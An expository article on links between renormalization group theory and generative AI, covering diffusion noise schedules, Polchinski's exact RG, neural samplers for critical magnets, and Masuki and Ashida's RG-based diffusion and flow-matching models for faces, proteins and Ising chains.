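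An RG step discards information, so nobody can recover the original arrangement of spins with certainty, but one can sample the missing spins from their probabilities given the spins that remain. In the Ising chain with coupling 1, a removed spin whose two neighbours are both +1 was itself +1 with probability 0.98. If its neighbours differ, the probability is 0.5. Four RG steps reduce the coupling from 1 to 0.01, so the surviving spins are almost independent. One can therefore generate a sample of the original chain by tossing a coin for every sixteenth spin and then filling the gaps in four rounds, using couplings of 0.11, 0.35, 0.66 and 1. Most systems have no such exact rules, so a network has to learn the probabilities.

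### Why noise removes fine detail first

A diffusion model trains on real images with noise added at many levels and learns to remove the noise, which lets it turn noise into images in small steps. Adding noise acts much like coarse-graining because of the statistics of natural data, even though it involves no averaging over neighbours.

Each of the waves, or modes, that make up a picture has a wavenumber k, which is larger for finer detail. Masuki and Ashida (2025), in *Generative diffusion model with inverse renormalization group flows*, found that the variance of mode k falls roughly as 1/k², both in photographs of faces and in the chains of atoms that form proteins. White noise, the usual kind, has the same variance in every mode. Noise of variance 0.01 therefore drowns the modes above k = 10, whose own variance is smaller than that, and leaves the coarser ones mostly intact:

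| Mode k | Variance in the data | Share of the noisy mode's variance that comes from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 4% |

Increasing the noise variance to 1 moves the boundary down to k = 1. The modes above it are then almost pure noise and independent of the others, so leaving them out loses almost no information. In this sense, adding noise integrates them out, and removing it step by step restores the modes from coarse to fine.

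This order depends on the data. If every mode had the same variance, the noise would obscure them all at the same time. An ordinary diffusion model trained on images therefore generates them from coarse to fine, whether or not its designers had RG in mind.

### The exact equation and its noise schedule

Wilson's version of RG removes short-wavelength modes with a sharp cutoff. The exact RG, in Joseph Polchinski's 1984 form, uses a smooth cutoff function K(k) that falls from one to zero around a wavenumber Λ. Lowering Λ removes more modes, and Polchinski's equation adjusts the interactions among the remaining ones so that their correlations stay exactly the same.

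Written for probabilities, this is the diffusion equation with drift that Berman and Klinger used. *Renormalization Group Flow as Optimal Transport* (2022) gave it a geometric meaning. Optimal transport measures the distance between two distributions by the least work needed to move probability from one to the other. Cotler and Rezchikov proved that, under this distance, Polchinski's flow is the path of steepest descent for a relative entropy. A suitably regularised version of this relative entropy changes in only one direction along the flow, which gives a precise measure of RG's irreversibility.

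For example, if a single mode starts with four times the variance of the Gaussian at the end of the flow, its relative entropy to that Gaussian falls from 0.81 at the start to 0.29 when K is 0.5 and 0.02 when K is 0.1. Ordinary diffusion with white noise is also a steepest descent in relative entropy, but RG differs from it in the order in which the modes disappear.

Masuki and Ashida turned the exact RG into a recipe for adding noise. At each stage, mode k becomes

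√K × (its original value) + √((1 − K)/k²) × (a standard Gaussian random number).

A mode that starts with variance 1/k² keeps that variance throughout. A Gaussian field with this spectrum is therefore a fixed point, and all data end up there once Λ is small enough. Masuki and Ashida added the rescaling factor √K. Without it, the removed modes shrink to zero, which made the network hard to train.

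They describe the noise schedule as fully determined by RG theory once the cutoff function is chosen. But they show in their supplement that every schedule with wavenumber-dependent noise corresponds to some cutoff function. The theory therefore constrains the schedule only if one also requires that information disappear as a function of k/Λ alone and that the 1/k² Gaussian be a fixed point. They also fit two constants to each dataset's spectrum, so the method still needs some information about the data.

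### Sampling magnets from coarse to fine

Simulating magnets near their critical point is a natural use for a reversed renormalisation flow. Standard simulations change a few spins at a time, but clusters of every size have to flip, so the simulations become extremely slow, a problem known as critical slowing down.

Li and Wang (2018), in *Neural Network Renormalization Group*, built a reversible network that takes spins in blocks of four. Some units reduce correlations between blocks. Others pass one of four values up to the next level and set the other three aside as noise. Because the network keeps the values it sets aside, its transformations really do form a group.

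Li and Wang trained the network on the energy function of a critical 16 × 16 Ising magnet, converted to continuous variables, with no example data. They then ran hybrid Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, on both the network's variables and the original ones. The measured spin correlations quickly reached the exact value with the network's variables, but the simulation on the original variables had not settled after the same number of steps. They report a clear gain even after counting the computation used for training. The baseline was weak for this magnet, though, because physicists already had cluster algorithms that flip whole groups of aligned spins and largely avoid the slowdown at the critical point.

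Each of the four variables at the top of the network responded to a separate region of the lattice, as a block spin would. Li and Wang point out that the variables need not match those of conventional RG, because the network learns whatever transformations lead to a Gaussian chosen in advance.

Marchand, Ozawa and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Conditional Renormalization Group*, fix the coarse-graining and learn only the reverse steps. A wavelet transform replaces each 2 × 2 block of values with one average and three differences, then repeats this on the averages. Their model learns the probability of the differences given the averages, one scale at a time, and generates samples from the coarsest scale to the finest.

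A field with variance 1/k² shows why this avoids critical slowing down. Between k = 1 and k = 128 the variance changes by a factor of about 16,000. A simple sampler needs steps small enough for the narrowest mode, so it takes a very long time to explore the widest one. Between k and 2k the variance changes only by a factor of four, however large the system. Marchand and colleagues confirmed the advantage over direct estimation and sampling for Gaussian fields and for the φ⁴ model, a continuous relative of the Ising magnet in which each site holds a real number and the energy includes its fourth power. They also applied the method to maps of gravitational lensing, which reflect the distribution of dark matter.

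### Good samples without the right flow

In *Renormalizing Diffusion Models*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2023) tested whether a network had learned the flow itself. Their forward process blurs a field slightly at each step and adds noise, so each site's change depends on its neighbours. They note that machine-learning researchers had already used the same process to generate images.

Cotler and Rezchikov trained networks on the φ⁴ model on a 20 × 20 lattice and tracked physical quantities along the flow, including the strength of the interaction. Defining these quantities required adding the rescaling by hand, because the blurring process does not include it. The baseline was a similar network trained only to match the fine-grained distribution. It often succeeded at that, but its intermediate stages did not reliably follow the true RG flow. Cotler and Rezchikov's network followed the flow much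 more closely, as one would expect, since its training used fields that had already gone through the RG. They did not report a gain in speed.

The baseline produced reasonable final samples without the right flow, and Cotler and Rezchikov could not see the difference by eye. A neural network's success at generating multiscale data therefore does not show that it has found an RG by itself.

Their results also depended on the form of RG. Blurring and Polchinski's cutoff gave similar flows for the interaction strength, within a factor of about two, although the fields looked completely different. Only the blurring version was easy to learn, and even that needed an extra term to make the average field decay. Polchinski's version suppressed the short waves so quickly that the network had difficulty restoring them. Masuki and Ashida's rescaling addresses the same problem.

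Zhao, Fogler and You (2025), in *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow*, also explicitly trained a network to perform RG, using a reversible network that learned the coarse-graining rule. They trained it to minimise mutual information, whereas Koch-Janusz and Ringel maximised the information that coarse variables share with distant spins. The network recovered the usual rule of dropping alternate sites for a one-dimensional Gaussian model and found a critical point in the two-dimensional φ⁴ model.

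### Faces and proteins

Masuki and Ashida compared their 2025 model with a standard white-noise diffusion model that used the same network. They trained both on CIFAR-10 and on 64 × 64 pixel photographs of faces, and scored them by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The RG model scored better, especially with fewer steps, and with a few hundred steps it matched or beat the standard model at a thousand. They report a speedup of about ten times, although the image runs they describe range only from 200 to 1,000 steps.

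RG theory explains less of this gain than it seems to. The image model uses K = Λ²/(Λ² + k²), which gives each mode the same signal-to-noise ratio as ordinary white noise does. The supplement shows that two diffusion models with the same ratios are equivalent, apart from a rescaling of each mode. The image model therefore destroys detail in exactly the same order as white noise. The table of modes above describes both, with Λ = 10 corresponding to a noise variance of 0.01.

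The gain must come from other differences. The rescaling changes the network's inputs, and the RG version spaces its noise levels evenly on a logarithmic scale. It also filters out modes that are already pure noise before they reach the network. Masuki and Ashida found that training was more stable than for the standard model even without this filter, and that adding it helped further. They did not separate the remaining effects. They also did not compare their method with the faster samplers available for standard diffusion models, though they suggest combining the two.

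Their protein experiment is a better test of the order itself, because it used a different cutoff function that makes the signal-to-noise ratio vary between modes. They trained on about 230,000 known structures and predicted the backbones of 182 proteins in about 90 steps. The RG model did better than the standard one on every measure they used, but both did worse than AlphaFold2, a specialised structure predictor. About one in 15 of the RG model's attempts failed outright. They excluded these failures from the mean position error but counted them as zeros on the other measures.

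### Rescaling and networks that see only a small window

Masuki and Ashida's earlier model rescaled the size of each mode but kept the lattice the same. The model in their *Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling* (2026) also moves to a coarser lattice whenever enough modes have become noise, a step that most applications of RG to networks leave out.

The new model is meant to generate large samples with a network that takes in only a small window. Such a network needs little compute, but ordinary generators need long-range information at intermediate noise levels, when the overall layout is taking shape. The new model therefore starts on the coarsest lattice, where a small window covers a large part of the sample. After each stage, it moves to a finer lattice by drawing the missing modes from a known Gaussian, and the network then shapes them. It uses flow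 matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns a smooth path from noise to data. The cutoff is now exponential, so the order does differ from that of white noise: 2% of the signal remains at k = 2Λ, compared with 20% under the earlier cutoff.

They tested the model on Ising chains of 1,024 spins, using a network with a window of 25 sites. The table gives the effect of coarsening for a chain with a correlation length of 256:

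| Sites in the lattice | Original spacings per site | Window, in original spacings | Correlation length, in current spacings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 25 | 256 |
| 256 | 4 | 100 | 64 |
| 64 | 16 | 400 | 16 |
| 16 | 64 | the whole chain | 4 |

The model reproduced the exact correlations for correlation lengths from 32 to 256. The same network trained by standard flow matching on the original lattice got the correlations badly wrong at distances beyond its window. The two models also differed on a second dataset, made of three random waves plus a little noise, whose correlations do not decay with distance.

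Masuki and Ashida also prove that the window needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the system's size, if the lattice is rescaled along the way. The proof assumes that interactions stay short-ranged relative to 1/Λ throughout the flow. Physicists have established related properties for some field theories, but the assumption is still a hypothesis for photographs.

On faces at 64 × 64 pixels, the RG model had much better FID scores than standard flow matching for windows of 32, 48 and 64 pixels, and its scores hardly changed with window size. The gap remained large at 64 pixels, which suggests that working scale by scale, with coarse-graining and rescaling combined, makes the task easier to learn as well as compensating for a small window. But the baseline had no multiscale structure, so the comparison cannot show whether the exact RG equation does better than other coarse-to-fine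 image generators.

At 256 × 256 pixels, Masuki and Ashida trained on 5,000 faces for about six days on a single graphics processor. The samples were more coherent than those of the baseline, but distant features often didn't match. For example, the two eyes could differ in shape or direction. They think a small window contains too little information about pose, lighting and identity, which affect the whole face, and suggest giving the network a separate summary of these global features.
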